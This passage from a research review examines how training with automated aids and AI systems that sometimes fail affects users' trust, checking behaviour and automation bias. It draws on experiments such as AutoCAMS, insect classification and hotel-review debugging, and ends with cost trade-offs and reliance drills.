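The experiment was too small to show that nothing carried over. With 11 or 12 people in each group, it was likely to detect a difference in checking only if that difference exceeded about 1.2 standard deviations. For the wrong diagnosis, the results are compatible with a gap of up to about 35 percentage points in either direction, so a benefit as large as the 62-point one for the first missed fault is unlikely. But the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of 16 points, which Reichenbach and colleagues found among students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis.

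### A test one week later

A later experiment compared the two kinds of failure and tested people a week after training. Forty-five people practised for three and a half hours on a simulated process control task with an automatic system for repairing faults. The system made no mistakes for some of them, gave wrong diagnoses to others, and missed faults for the rest. In the three-hour test, everyone experienced both a wrong diagnosis and a missed fault.

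People who had practised with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. This agrees with the result in Berlin and makes it less likely that the students there just needed more time to absorb the lesson. Overall, automation bias led to many more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one, so practice with missed faults alone left people exposed to the more harmful kind of failure.

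Practice with an aid that misses some faults could even make people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis than error-free training would. If the aid correctly diagnoses every fault it does detect, people may learn to worry only when it is silent and to trust its diagnosis when the alarm sounds. High automation bias after such practice is not enough to show this effect, because people can be just as biased after error-free training. In the Berlin study, the two groups followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often, so the practice seems to have made little difference there.

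Training also made the groups' trust differ, but these differences disappeared during the test. Both the Bayesian account and the delta rule predict this, since people who see the same things for three hours should come to similar estimates. The groups may still have behaved differently, because people who trust an aid equally can check it differently.

In another experiment, with more extreme training, forty people practised for three hours with automation that was either always right or right half the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either always right or right 60% of the time. The reliability of the automation in training had no strong effect on how well they performed or how complacent they were in the test. They became complacent when the automation in the test itself was highly reliable.

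This is perhaps the best evidence that people adapt to the aid in front of them, whatever they saw in training. It contrasts with the lasting distrust that Holland and Neyedli found after a 50% reliable start, although their result concerned trust ratings. The participants could also choose between six levels of automation. Most picked a level that did most of the work but left them the decisions, and they seldom changed it. These strong preferences may have hidden a moderate effect of training, especially with only 40 people.

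### Beliefs that carry over

Distrust of one function of an aid sometimes spreads to its other functions. Bahner and colleagues contrast their result with Muir and Moray's earlier finding that distrust spreads between separate functions of a system. Research on airline passengers has found that when one part of an aircraft fails, people tend to distrust other parts, even independent ones. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails might lose trust only in the cruise control, or in the car's other automated functions too. Which of these happens is an unresolved question, according to *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022).

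*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs about an AI system carry over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 US participants did three tasks with a simulated AI assistant, in random order, with ten cases in each. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then learned the correct answer. Before each task and after each case, they estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

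When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 points higher in a simpler analysis. If one person finished a task believing the AI was right 80% of the time and another finished it believing 40%, their estimates would be about 12 to 17 points apart at the start of the next task, before they saw the AI attempt it. Higher estimates also led people to let the AI answer more often.

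Personality could explain some of this link, since a person who is optimistic about AI will be optimistic in every task. Biswas and colleagues found that people with a greater general tendency to trust automation started with higher estimates. But the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, as long as the analysis did not include what the participant had come to believe. Because the order of the tasks was random, this suggests that people's experience in one task changed what they expected in another.

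Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because, in their view, a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. Participants used the same assistant throughout and could not have known that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task, so seeing it fail at grammar gave them at least some reason to doubt its travel plans.

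A carry-over this small is also compatible with the Berlin results. Seeing two missed faults in ten lowers a Bayesian trainee's estimate of how well the aid detects faults by 17 points. If 30% of that carried over to the aid's diagnoses, trust in them would fall by about 5 points, and an experiment with 23 people could hardly detect the effect of that change on checking. The Berlin trainees had also seen at least eight correct diagnoses, while the participants in the AI experiment gave their first estimate before seeing any of the new task. Distrust may spread mainly to functions that people have not yet seen working.

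People often use general-purpose AI models for tasks they never practised in training. A failure in one training task might make them slightly more cautious in other tasks, including those the model does well. They would still not know what the model's mistakes in the other tasks look like.

Carried-over beliefs may also last, because participants changed their estimates slowly. To find out how much weight people gave to their starting estimate, Biswas and colleagues asked what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. For example, someone who starts at 70% and would move to 73% or 63% is treating the starting estimate as worth nine cases:

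(9 × 0.70 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.73 and (9 × 0.70 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.63

Participants' estimates then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own answers implied. If two Bayesian learners each give their starting estimate the weight of nine cases, the gap between their estimates halves after nine more cases. If they moved only half as far, three-quarters of the gap would remain.

### How soon the others catch up

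In Berlin, the advantage of having seen missed faults in training was almost gone by the second missed fault in the test because the warned-only group had improved. That group's rate of failing to catch the fault fell from 80% to 22.2%, presumably because its members had by then experienced a missed fault too. The rate for students who had seen missed faults in training stayed at 18.2%. With so few students, the true difference between the groups at the second fault could still be more than 30 points in either direction.

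Students who saw the aid fail in training thus learned early what the others learned from its first miss in the test. The benefit of learning this early depends on how much harm the first miss does and whether people find out about it. If they never find out, those who saw no failure in training would not catch up, and the others' advantage could last much longer than it did in the laboratory.

### How quickly trust recovers

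Trust takes time to recover even when a fault is brief. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could use automatic controllers or take over by hand. In the first of four experiments, both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested recovery more directly with an online version of a medical X-ray task. Each participant received support that was perfect at first, then imperfect, and then perfect again. Trust ratings, estimates of reliability and trusting behaviour all fell after the failures and then recovered. Some participants believed the support came from an AI, others from a human expert or a novice. They trusted the expert most and the novice least, but Rieger and colleagues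 found no difference in how readily participants forgave each one.

The failures in that experiment therefore had a largely temporary effect. But every participant went through all three phases, so there was no comparison group that never saw a failure. People may have recovered most of their trust but remained a little more careful than they would have been without the failures.

These experiments measure recovery in cases, and the same number of cases can take very different lengths of time. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust recovered gradually over the 15 correct diagnoses after an early failure, but stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. Someone who uses an aid 50 times a day would see 15 cases in less than a day, while an operator who gets one alarm a month would need 15 months. By then the operator might have forgotten the failure, or might remember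 it better because so little else had happened. The longest gap between training and test in these experiments was one week, which is too short to show which.

### Whether checking lasts longer

Recovered trust matters less if people keep checking the aid. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which suggests that checking should fall as trust returns. The results of Rieger and colleagues also suggest this, since behaviour recovered along with the ratings.

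In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, however, checking stayed high while trust recovered. Over the session, the gap in trust between students who had seen an early failure and the other students changed significantly, but the gap in checking showed no sign of changing. Bahner and colleagues found something similar when the aid was silent. Students who had seen missed faults kept looking at more readings than the others, and the difference did not shrink significantly over the first nine faults.

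People may check automation unusually often in AutoCAMS. The students in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues had learned to diagnose faults by hand and knew they should check every diagnosis. Even those without an early failure opened 92% of the necessary readings. With scores so close to the maximum, there was little room for the early failure's effect to grow, and a slow decline would have been hard to detect among 44 people.

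The experiments may also have measured different things. People open a reading to look for mistakes, which is separate from deciding whether to follow the advice. Someone can check every recommendation and still accept more of them as the aid proves right. It would be a good sign for a trainer if people followed the aid more readily but checked it as much as before.

Trust ratings and checking can therefore recover at different speeds, but the evidence comes mainly from one two-hour experiment. To decide whether people need another training session, a trainer should look at how they check the aid, since their trust may have recovered long before their checking habits changed. A trainer who asks only about trust may mistake a careful operator for a complacent one.

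### Noticing that an aid has got worse

Training can show people only how reliable an aid is at the time. If the aid later gets worse and nobody tells them, they have to work it out from its mistakes. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how far reliability has to fall before people report it.

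One study reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. Each person completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with 60 to 100 practice trials, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become less reliable.

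Tan and colleagues estimated how far an aid's reliability would have to fall for there to be a 50% chance of a report. After 20 trials, the estimate was 18.2 percentage points for the 75% aid and 15.7 for the 90% aid. Both figures are extrapolations, because the experiment included no fall of more than 10 points. After 100 trials, the estimates were 2.5 and 4.6 points.

So people seem to have been better at noticing a small decline in the less reliable aid, but they were also more likely to report a decline in that aid when there was none. The table gives the chance that a typical participant pressed the button within 100 trials, calculated from Tan and colleagues' fitted curves.

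| Fall in reliability | Aid was 75% reliable in training | Aid was 90% reliable in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

A 5-point fall raised the chance of a report by 37 points for the 75% aid and by about 47 points for the 90% aid. Participants who had practised with the better aid were slower to report a failure, but their reports more accurately reflected whether anything had changed.

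Statistics alone would lead us to expect this. If errors occur independently, the number of errors in n cases has a standard deviation of

√(n × r × (1 − r))

Over 100 cases, a 90% reliable aid makes about ten errors, give or take three. A 75% reliable aid makes about 25, give or take four or five. Five extra errors are therefore easier to notice with the more reliable aid.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record in training makes people dismiss an aid's early mistakes as chance. This is a danger, but early on the judgement is often correct. When a 90% reliable aid drops to 80%, the expected number of errors in 20 cases rises only from two to four. A typical participant had a 14% chance of reporting a fall that size within 20 trials, and nobody could have done much better without many false alarms.

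Participants also differed widely in how readily they pressed the button. With a 75% reliable aid that had not changed, a participant one standard deviation more ready to press it than was typical had about a 75% chance of reporting a failure, compared with 6% for one who was one standard deviation less ready. Telling everyone to be more alert would probably help the less ready participant, but it might lead the more ready one to reject an aid that was working as well as before.

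Tan and colleagues recommend training people to recognise small declines and giving them displays that summarise an aid's recent record, so that they do not have to remember scattered mistakes. Such a display works only if someone finds out when the aid is wrong. The participants were told to watch for a decline and checked the aid's outputs, so they had a better chance of noticing one than most people have at work. Someone who checks one output in five would need 500 cases to gather as much evidence as the participants could in 100.

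## Whether users can recognise the errors they are shown

A trainer who puts a mistake into a practice session also has to make sure that trainees notice it. Bahner and colleagues did this by giving trainees feedback. Without feedback, a trainee who accepts a wrong answer counts it as one more success. If a trainee recognises any single error with probability d, and each error is a separate chance to notice, the chance of recognising none of k errors is

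(1 − d)^k

If the aid makes two errors in a ten-case session, a trainee who recognises half of all errors has a 25% chance of noticing neither, and one who recognises a fifth has a 64% chance. A trainee who misses both will leave with the same opinion of the aid as someone whose aid made no mistakes.

### Judging an aid without feedback

In the colour task, people who got no feedback could judge the aid mainly by how often it agreed with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) includes a model of a learner who does this and treats every agreement as a correct answer. If there are two possible answers, a user who is right with probability p and an aid that is right with probability r will agree with probability

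pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

This assumes that their errors are independent. The table compares an aid that is right 90% of the time with one that only guesses.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with the 90% aid | Agreement with the guessing aid | Cases needed to tell the aids apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 58% | 50% | About 156 |
| 75% | 70% | 50% | 25 |
| 95% | 86% | 50% | 8 |

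The last column shows when the gap in agreement reaches two standard errors. A beginner who is right 60% of the time would need more practice than most courses offer to tell a very good aid from a useless one. The method also works only if people form their own answer first. Someone who reads the aid's answers before thinking may agree with nearly all of them, so even a poor aid can seem to make no mistakes.

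Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much feedback matters. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students answered again and learned which answer was correct.

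In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance.

A second experiment, with 128 students, gave no feedback, and the model's record made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. In their summary of all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

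The students in the first experiment had read that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but they had little ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 82% of students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, which is not a significant difference. On that question, students' average confidence in their answer rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

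Even with feedback, most of the students who had seen the model fail four times out of four switched from their original answer. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would have expected the model to be right one time in six, and would not have switched. However, the model's arguments were meant to persuade the students of false answers, so its errors were probably harder to resist than an ordinary aid's mistakes.

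### Experts and novices

Experts can often tell that an answer is wrong without feedback. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared 55 people who had studied entomology at university for at least a year with 56 novices, most of them computing students. Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly from an AI classifier and a highlighted region meant to explain it. The researchers had made 19 of the names right and 21 wrong, an accuracy of 47.5%.

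About half of each group saw all the correct names first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs and estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end.

The order made no significant difference to the novices, who overestimated the classifier's accuracy either way, but it mattered a great deal to the experts. Experts who saw the correct names first started with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared, and 21 of these 28 people described the decline in their comments. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, which rose only slightly even though the last 19 names were all correct. Eight of these 27 people said their trust increased, while 11 said they distrusted the classifier throughout. One noticed the improvement but wrote that "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

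Averaged over the whole session, trust was significantly lower among experts who saw the errors first. This average is limited evidence of a lasting impression, because the trust of anyone who learns gradually will lag behind the aid's performance. A delta-rule learner with a starting estimate of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 would average 0.54 over the eight ratings if the correct names came first, and 0.41 if the errors did. But after seeing the errors first, that learner would still finish at 0.87, following 19 correct names in a row, whereas the experts' trust hardly rose. A simple lag cannot explain that.

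Still, 21 consecutive errors is far more than any trainer would plan. The experts could also identify many of the insects on their own, so they had little reason to trust the classifier again.

Nourani, King and Ragan suggest that the novices trusted the classifier because they could not recognise its errors. The two groups differed in other ways too, and computing students may expect more of a classifier than entomologists do. The experiment by Jones and colleagues makes the first explanation more plausible, since their students knew as little as novices but adjusted their reliance once they had feedback.

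Knowing a subject does not guarantee that people will catch an aid's errors. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that people, including experts, followed wrong machine-learning recommendations on tasks they mostly got right when working alone. They followed wrong recommendations less often than correct ones, so they must have recognised some of the errors. Giving them information about the system did not make them more accurate. People can also look at contrary information without taking it in, as some of the AutoCAMS students did.

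Confident users can make the opposite mistake and see an error where there is none. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines cases in which someone held a strong view, received AI advice that contradicted it, and barely changed their mind. The AI seemed obviously wrong to that person, whether or not it was. This apparent error had very little effect on the next task, where people moved towards the AI's advice by 0.007 less than usual on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for other differences.

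### Teaching people to recognise errors

If experts recognise more errors, teaching novices the task should help them do the same. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a short workshop on medical trainees who were new to reading lung scans. Everyone attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. In one version of the workshop, trainees also saw an AI's markings and predictions for each case. The trainees then judged whether the nodules in 30 new scans were benign or malignant.

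Of the 336 trainees, 168 had the AI's help with the 30 new scans, and the AI was right about 25 of them. Trainees from the AI workshop judged 81% of the scans correctly, compared with 76% for those from the ordinary workshop. The AI workshop improved accuracy by making trainees less likely to reject the AI's correct predictions (16% against 23%), but it did not make them better at rejecting its wrong ones (66% against 67%).

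He, Li and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from a second analysis, in which they counted the AI's prediction as malignant only if its probability was above 95%, instead of 50%. Trainees from the AI workshop then rejected 81% of the wrong predictions, compared with 71% for the others. But the stricter cut-off raised the number of wrong predictions from 5 to 13, judging by the sample sizes in the statistical tests. At least eight of the 13 must be malignant scans that the AI had rated as more likely malignant than benign. A trainee who called such a scan malignant was agreeing with the probability on the screen, so the difference in rejection rates is poor evidence that the workshop helped trainees recognise errors.

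People may not need to recognise an error if the aid gives them a clue about when to expect one. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's stated confidence in its answers, and over repeated trials they became better at judging when it was right. They improved even when that confidence was systematically distorted or inverted. A trainee who has learned that an aid often fails when its confidence is low knows which answers to check, even if they don't look wrong.

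### Strengths first or weaknesses first

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied the order of errors in a task that needs no special knowledge. They asked 110 university students to check whether the staff in 30 cooking videos had followed nine kitchen rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. Their search tool used AI to recognise activities. The students chose an action, an object and a location, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. They could then watch any video to see whether the tool was right.

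Four of the nine rules involved things the tool detected well, four involved things it often got wrong, and the ninth checked whether students were paying attention. *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), an early report on the experiment, puts the tool's accuracy on each of its strengths above 92%. All the students worked on the same rules, but 57 saw the tool's strengths first and 53 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments the tool had used, what it had detected in them and its level of confidence.

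| Measure | Result | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the rules | More among students who met strengths first | 0.058 |
| Estimated accuracy on the tool's strengths | Lower among students who met weaknesses first, who underestimated the tool | 0.056 |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower among students who met weaknesses first | 0.036 |

The difference in wrong answers is about half a standard deviation. Nourani, Roy and colleagues attribute it to automation bias, arguing that the students who saw the tool's strengths first came to rely on it and then followed it when it was wrong. This is plausible, but those students also reached the difficult rules last, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. A third group with the rules in mixed order would have helped separate the two explanations.

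The explanations did not significantly reduce wrong answers or improve the students' estimates of the tool's accuracy. Students who saw them made fewer searches per rule and were more confident when they predicted how the tool would classify new images. But both groups got only 60% of these predictions right, when guessing would have got 50%. The explanations seem to have made students feel that they understood the tool without improving their understanding.

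The order also made no significant difference to how well students judged the tool's weaknesses. Nourani, Roy and colleagues suspect that many errors went unnoticed because of where they appeared. If the tool wrongly listed a video as a match, students would probably notice, because the list of matches was usually short and they had reason to watch those videos. If it missed a video, that video sat in a longer list that few people would search. The same problem affects any aid that only reports what it finds. Trainees will see its false alarms for themselves, but a trainer may have to point out its misses.

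Nourani, Roy and colleagues, in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, report these results again, so the three papers amount to one experiment. Nourani, Hashky and Ragan (2024), in *User Profiling in Human-AI Design*, provide new evidence from 376 participants who did the same task, all with explanations. Those who saw the tool's strengths first again made more mistakes, and they also worked faster. The difference in mistakes was about a quarter of a standard deviation, half as large as before. This time the order had no overall effect on how well people judged the tool's strengths, so that part of the original result is less certain.

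Nourani, Hashky and Ragan also estimated how often each person's answers agreed with the tool's. This would have been a more direct test of automation bias, but the order effects they report for the task itself are on speed and mistakes.

The researchers also wanted to know which users are most swayed by first impressions. Before the task, participants completed questionnaires about their personality, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 194 "AI skeptics" and 182 "AI optimists". The order of the rules affected both groups' mistakes to a similar extent. Among people who met strengths first, the sceptics underestimated the tool's strengths more than the optimists did, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). A trainer therefore could not use these questionnaires to identify who most needs to see an aid fail.

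### Advice that people can check for themselves

People who can easily check an aid's advice seem to recover better from a bad start. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart (*Second Chance for a First Impression?*, 2021). In each session, participants twice searched a list of 12 houses for the only one that met a client's requirements. They could ask an automated system for a suggestion and then open the listing to check it. The system was either right or wrong for a whole session, and eight groups covered every possible sequence.

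Most people recognised the errors. Those who asked for a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong. When the first session was bad and the next two were good, trust rose after each good session. Groups with one bad session and two good ones had similar average trust, whichever session was bad.

When only one of the three sessions was good, average trust was significantly higher if that session came first than if it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter, but comparing averages is biased towards early successes. If trust fades slowly, a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only the final one.

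Some people had little chance to notice whether the system was right. Twenty-six participants never asked for a suggestion. In the group that received only wrong suggestions, the share who asked fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last.

The people searching for houses recovered their trust, while most of the entomologists did not. The house system made only two errors in a bad session and saved people from looking through 12 listings. People may be more willing to try an aid again if its good advice saves them work and its bad advice is easy to reject.

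### Why order matters when accuracy is the same

The order in which an aid makes mistakes can affect which ones people notice, as well as how they remember them. Suppose an aid makes four mistakes in 20 cases, and a trainee checks all of the first ten cases but only one in five of the rest. If the mistakes all come in the first half, the trainee notices all four and concludes that the aid is 80% reliable. If they all come in the second half, the trainee notices fewer than one on average, and the aid seems about 96% reliable. The order biases the trainee's estimate because checking declines over time, even though the trainee gives every observed case equal weight.

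People may also interpret later cases in light of earlier ones. Nourani, Roy and colleagues describe a tendency to look for information that confirms a first assumption. A user who thinks well of an aid may dismiss a doubtful answer as a slip, while one who has seen it fail may take the same answer as further proof that the aid is poor.

Demonstrations of new products often open with successes. This teaches the audience what the aid is good at and keeps experts from rejecting it before they have seen it work. But by the time failures appear, people may have stopped checking. Nourani, Roy and colleagues suggest starting mainly with strengths, showing an occasional error and explaining why it happened. Nourani, King and Ragan similarly recommend showing both correct and incorrect examples at the start, though neither group tested its advice.

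Changing the order of the examples may have no effect on novices. In the insect experiment, novices trusted the classifier about equally whether its 21 errors came first or last. If they could not tell which names were wrong, a better-balanced demonstration would have looked the same to them, and they would have needed someone to mark the errors.

Trainees asked to find and correct the errors themselves would be less likely to overlook them, but they may also trust the automation less. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system's mistakes trusted it less than people who only watched, even when they saw its accuracy improve.

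## How many failures training should contain

Showing trainees an aid's failures may stop them from following its wrong advice, but it may also lead them to reject some of its good advice. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the aid fails and how serious each kind of error is.

### A worked example

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 20.4% of students who had seen no earlier failure followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one. An aid that is right 95% of the time will be wrong in about 50 of 1,000 cases. At the experiment's rates, seeing a failure beforehand would reduce the number of those wrong diagnoses that trainees follow from about ten to about two.

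The other 950 recommendations are correct. If rejecting a correct recommendation does as much harm as following a wrong one, the benefit disappears once exposure makes trainees reject eight more of them, or about 0.8%. A trainer who tested someone on 100 correct recommendations would probably not notice a change that small.

For other aids and other costs, the break-even point is

extra share of correct advice rejected = k × d × (1 − r) ÷ r

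Here r is the aid's reliability, d is the fall in the commission error rate (0.159 in this example), and k is how many times worse it is to follow wrong advice than to reject correct advice.

| Aid's reliability | Both errors cost the same | Following wrong advice is 5 times worse | Following wrong advice is 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 95% | 0.8% | 4% | 17% |
| 80% | 4% | 20% | 80% |

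The margin is smallest for the most reliable aids, because they make few errors for people to catch and give a lot of correct advice that people could wrongly reject. These aids are also the most likely to get through a practice session without a mistake. Trainers who have to add a failure on purpose therefore have the most reason to check that it doesn't discourage people from using the aid.

In many jobs, following wrong advice is clearly worse than rejecting correct advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about ASHAs, community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so she does no worse than she would have without the chatbot. If she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. But this argument depends on the old standard of care still being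 available. If a hospital has replaced a second radiologist with an automated aid, a doctor who wrongly dismisses the aid's warning has nobody else to catch the tumour.

Failure exposure can also slow trainees down. If they spend ten extra seconds checking each of the 1,000 cases, they will spend nearly three hours preventing eight wrong actions, or about 21 minutes for each one. That would be a small amount of time in a control room but a large one in an office that sorts customer emails. The students in the AutoCAMS experiment checked more without taking significantly longer, but this may not be possible in other tasks.

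People may also stop checking if it takes too much effort. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

The estimate of eight prevented errors needs a good deal of caution because both error rates come from a single wrong diagnosis that surprised students at the end of a session. Over 1,000 cases, the aid would be wrong about 50 times, and trainees who had seen no failure in practice would learn from the first few. If they caught up completely after one, seeing failures in training would prevent only 0.16 wrong actions per trainee, or about one for every six people trained, however many cases followed. Training with failures would then do more harm than good if it led each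 trainee to reject just one extra correct recommendation, unless following wrong advice was more than about six times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

Trainees who never find out that the aid was wrong cannot catch up this way, so the estimate of eight prevented errors is more realistic for them. Even for them, the confidence interval for the difference between the two rates corresponds to between one and 15 prevented errors. The extra rejections also may not last, since trust often recovers as the aid gives more correct answers.

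### A trial of debugging

The two error rates describe only what people did when the aid was wrong. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, also measured what people did when it was right. They asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI system's verdict with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They took a test of ten reviews, practised on eight, and took a second test of ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each test.

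All four groups practiced on the same eight reviews, four of which the AI got wrong. Three of the groups "debugged" the AI, which the researchers hoped would teach them when to rely on it. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong, said whether they agreed with the verdict, and then learned whether the AI had been right and which highlights they should have changed. The fourth group judged the reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

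| Average for people who debugged the AI | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant. People had become less willing to take good advice and were no better at resisting bad advice.

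This kind of practice was a poor match for these participants, because they already trusted the AI too little. On average, they thought it had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. They would have answered 80% correctly by accepting every verdict. The practice then showed them an AI that failed half the time. Before adding failures to a course, a trainer should find out whether trainees rely on the aid too much.

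The result is weaker evidence that seeing failures does harm. He and colleagues found no significant difference between the four groups in how much their reliance or accuracy changed, so the fall may have had another cause, such as tiredness. Participants took 51 minutes on average, although the researchers had expected 30. The group that did no debugging also received wrong advice on four of the eight practice reviews, so no one in the experiment practised with an error-free AI.

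### Number and frequency

If failures appear only at the aid's true rate, a short training session will often include none. Most trainers who want trainees to see one will therefore have to show failures more often than they really happen, which makes the aid look less reliable than it is. For example, one failure in ten cases makes a 95% reliable aid look 90% reliable. Showing one failure at the true rate takes 20 cases for that aid and 100 for a 99% reliable one.

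No experiment seems to have compared one training failure with two or five, or the aid's true failure rate with a higher one, and then measured both kinds of error. The worked example gives a reason to stop at one failure. If the first failure prevents eight out of ten wrong actions, further failures can prevent only about two more. Even if a second failure prevented both, rejecting another 0.24% of the correct recommendations would cancel the gain.

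Some evidence supports showing trainees several failures. Rodriguez (2023) varied the reliability of AI systems across several experiments in *“Good Enough” Agents*. In one, with 119 people, lower reliability could help participants calibrate their trust because it let them recognise multiple wrong cues. In another, pilots who met failures in 75% of test trials were better at identifying and diagnosing them than those who met failures in 25%. But in both cases the researchers measured the benefit while people were still using an unreliable system, so it might not last when they return to an aid that rarely fails.

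If training includes several failures, the trainer can also tell trainees how often the aid really fails. This may let them benefit from seeing the failures without getting a false impression of the aid's reliability. Chung and Yang did this when they selected their practice trials, but did not test whether it worked. Trainees may remember the failures better than the stated failure rate.

### Types of failure

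Training for an aid that can miss a fault or misdiagnose it needs at least two failures, one of each kind, because experience with one kind gave little protection against the other in the AutoCAMS experiments. The researchers gave each group only one kind, so they did not test a course that contained both.

The more types of failure training covers, the more cases it needs to show failures at their true rate. If ten cases include one missed fault and one wrong diagnosis, the aid looks 80% reliable. Showing both at the true rate of a 95% reliable aid would take 40 cases. A trainer could save time by demonstrating some failures separately, because trainees would be less likely to count these when judging the aid's reliability. However, they might also take a demonstration less seriously than a mistake they didn't expect.

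### Timing

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students had a short practice in which the aid made no mistakes before they saw the early failure. This order also seems sensible for training. Kim and colleagues found that an error at the start of use lowered reliance for longer than a later one, and a trainee who has already seen a few successes has some reason to keep using the aid.

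The debugging trial comes closest to a direct test. Some participants saw the AI's good performance first, some saw its failures first, and others saw a random order. The order made no significant difference. He and colleagues point out that 14 of the 60 people who saw the good performance first went on to match or beat the AI's accuracy without simply accepting every verdict, compared with 9 of the 58 who saw the failures first. Chance could easily produce that gap, and 11 of the 57 people who did no debugging also met that standard.

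If the failure comes at the very end of training, the trainee has no time left to regain trust in the aid or to practise checking it while it is working normally.

### Explanations

Trainees who are given an explanation for a failure can learn where to look for the next one. In the earlier example of an aid that is right on 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, the hard cases are 30% of the work but produce 90% of the mistakes. A trainee who knows this, and can tell which cases are hard, can check only those and still have a chance to catch most of the mistakes. Without an explanation, the same trainee might start doubting all of the aid's recommendations.

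Dzindolet and colleagues' earlier finding supports this, since people who knew why an aid might err were less likely to distrust a reliable one after seeing its mistakes. But that result is about trust and does not show that an explanation helps people catch later errors. In the debugging trial, everyone who debugged the AI got the same detailed feedback, so the trial cannot show how much the feedback contributed. To measure the effect of explanations directly, researchers could give two groups the same training failures, explain the failures to only one group, and then test both with correct and incorrect advice.

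### Refresher sessions

It is also unknown whether an operator needs to see another failure after a month or after five years, because none of these experiments tested people more than a week after training.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing people during their ordinary work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI system's advice to see whether the user notices. Users pass if they report the mistake. If they accept it, they get a warning, and may have to take a course if the problem continues. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

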